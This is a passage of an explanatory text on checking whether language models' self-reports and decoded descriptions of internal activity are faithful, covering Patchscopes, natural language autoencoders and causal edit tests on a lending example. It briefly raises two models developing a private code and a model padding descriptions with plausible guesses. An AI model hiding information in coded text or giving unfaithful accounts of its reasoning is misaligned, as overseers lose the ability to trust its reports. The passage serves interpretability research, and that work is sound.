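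These experiments provide good evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but they don't justify believing reports in general. The best success rate was one in five, for strong and artificial states, and even a successful report may include made-up details along with the right concept. To check a report such as "I refused because of the debts", a researcher would have to change the state that represents the debts and see whether the report and the decision both change. If the report stays the same, it is based on something else, perhaps what such models usually write.

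### Translating activity into sentences

Other methods use the model's internal activity rather than its own account. In 2024 Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google introduced Patchscopes, which copies the activity for a word from one run into a second run whose prompt calls for a description. The model continues the prompt as if the copied activity were part of it, and the continuation is a rough translation of that activity into words.

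A natural language autoencoder learns to translate. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but what lies between its two halves is a piece of text instead of a list of active units. One language model, E, turns the activity x into a description. Another, D, gets only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. Training reduces the error

‖x − D(E(x))‖²,

so descriptions that preserve more of the activity do better. Nobody has to label the activity in advance, and the result is a sentence instead of a set of units that a person still has to name.

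A small error shows that the description contains information about the activity, but not that it means what a reader takes it to mean. The two language models might come to use certain words as a private code, so researchers should reword the description and check that D can still rebuild the activity, much as Lanham and colleagues reworded chains of thought. The first model might also pad the description with plausible guesses. If it has learned that applications with heavy debts usually include a missed payment, it may write "missed payment and heavy debts" when the activity represents only the debts. To help find such padding, researchers could delete one claim at a time and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes.

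The strongest check is to edit the sentence, turn it back into activity, and insert that activity into the original network. Suppose the lender's applicant is described as "missed payment, heavy debts, long-held job". A researcher could change "missed payment" to "no missed payment", have D produce the corresponding activity, and insert it into the lending network. If the description was right and the network uses that information, the refusal should become an approval. Changing a detail the network does not use should not affect the decision. The test covers only the information at one layer, and the steps that produced it would need separate tests.

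Research in 2026 has also addressed verbalizable representations, which are internal states whose content a model can put into words. Whether a state is verbalizable is separate from whether it affects the answer. A network might use an applicant's address without being able to report it, or report the address correctly although it played no part in the decision. Researchers must change the state and check whether the report changes to match to show that it is verbalizable, and whether the decision changes to show that it belongs in the explanation of a refusal.
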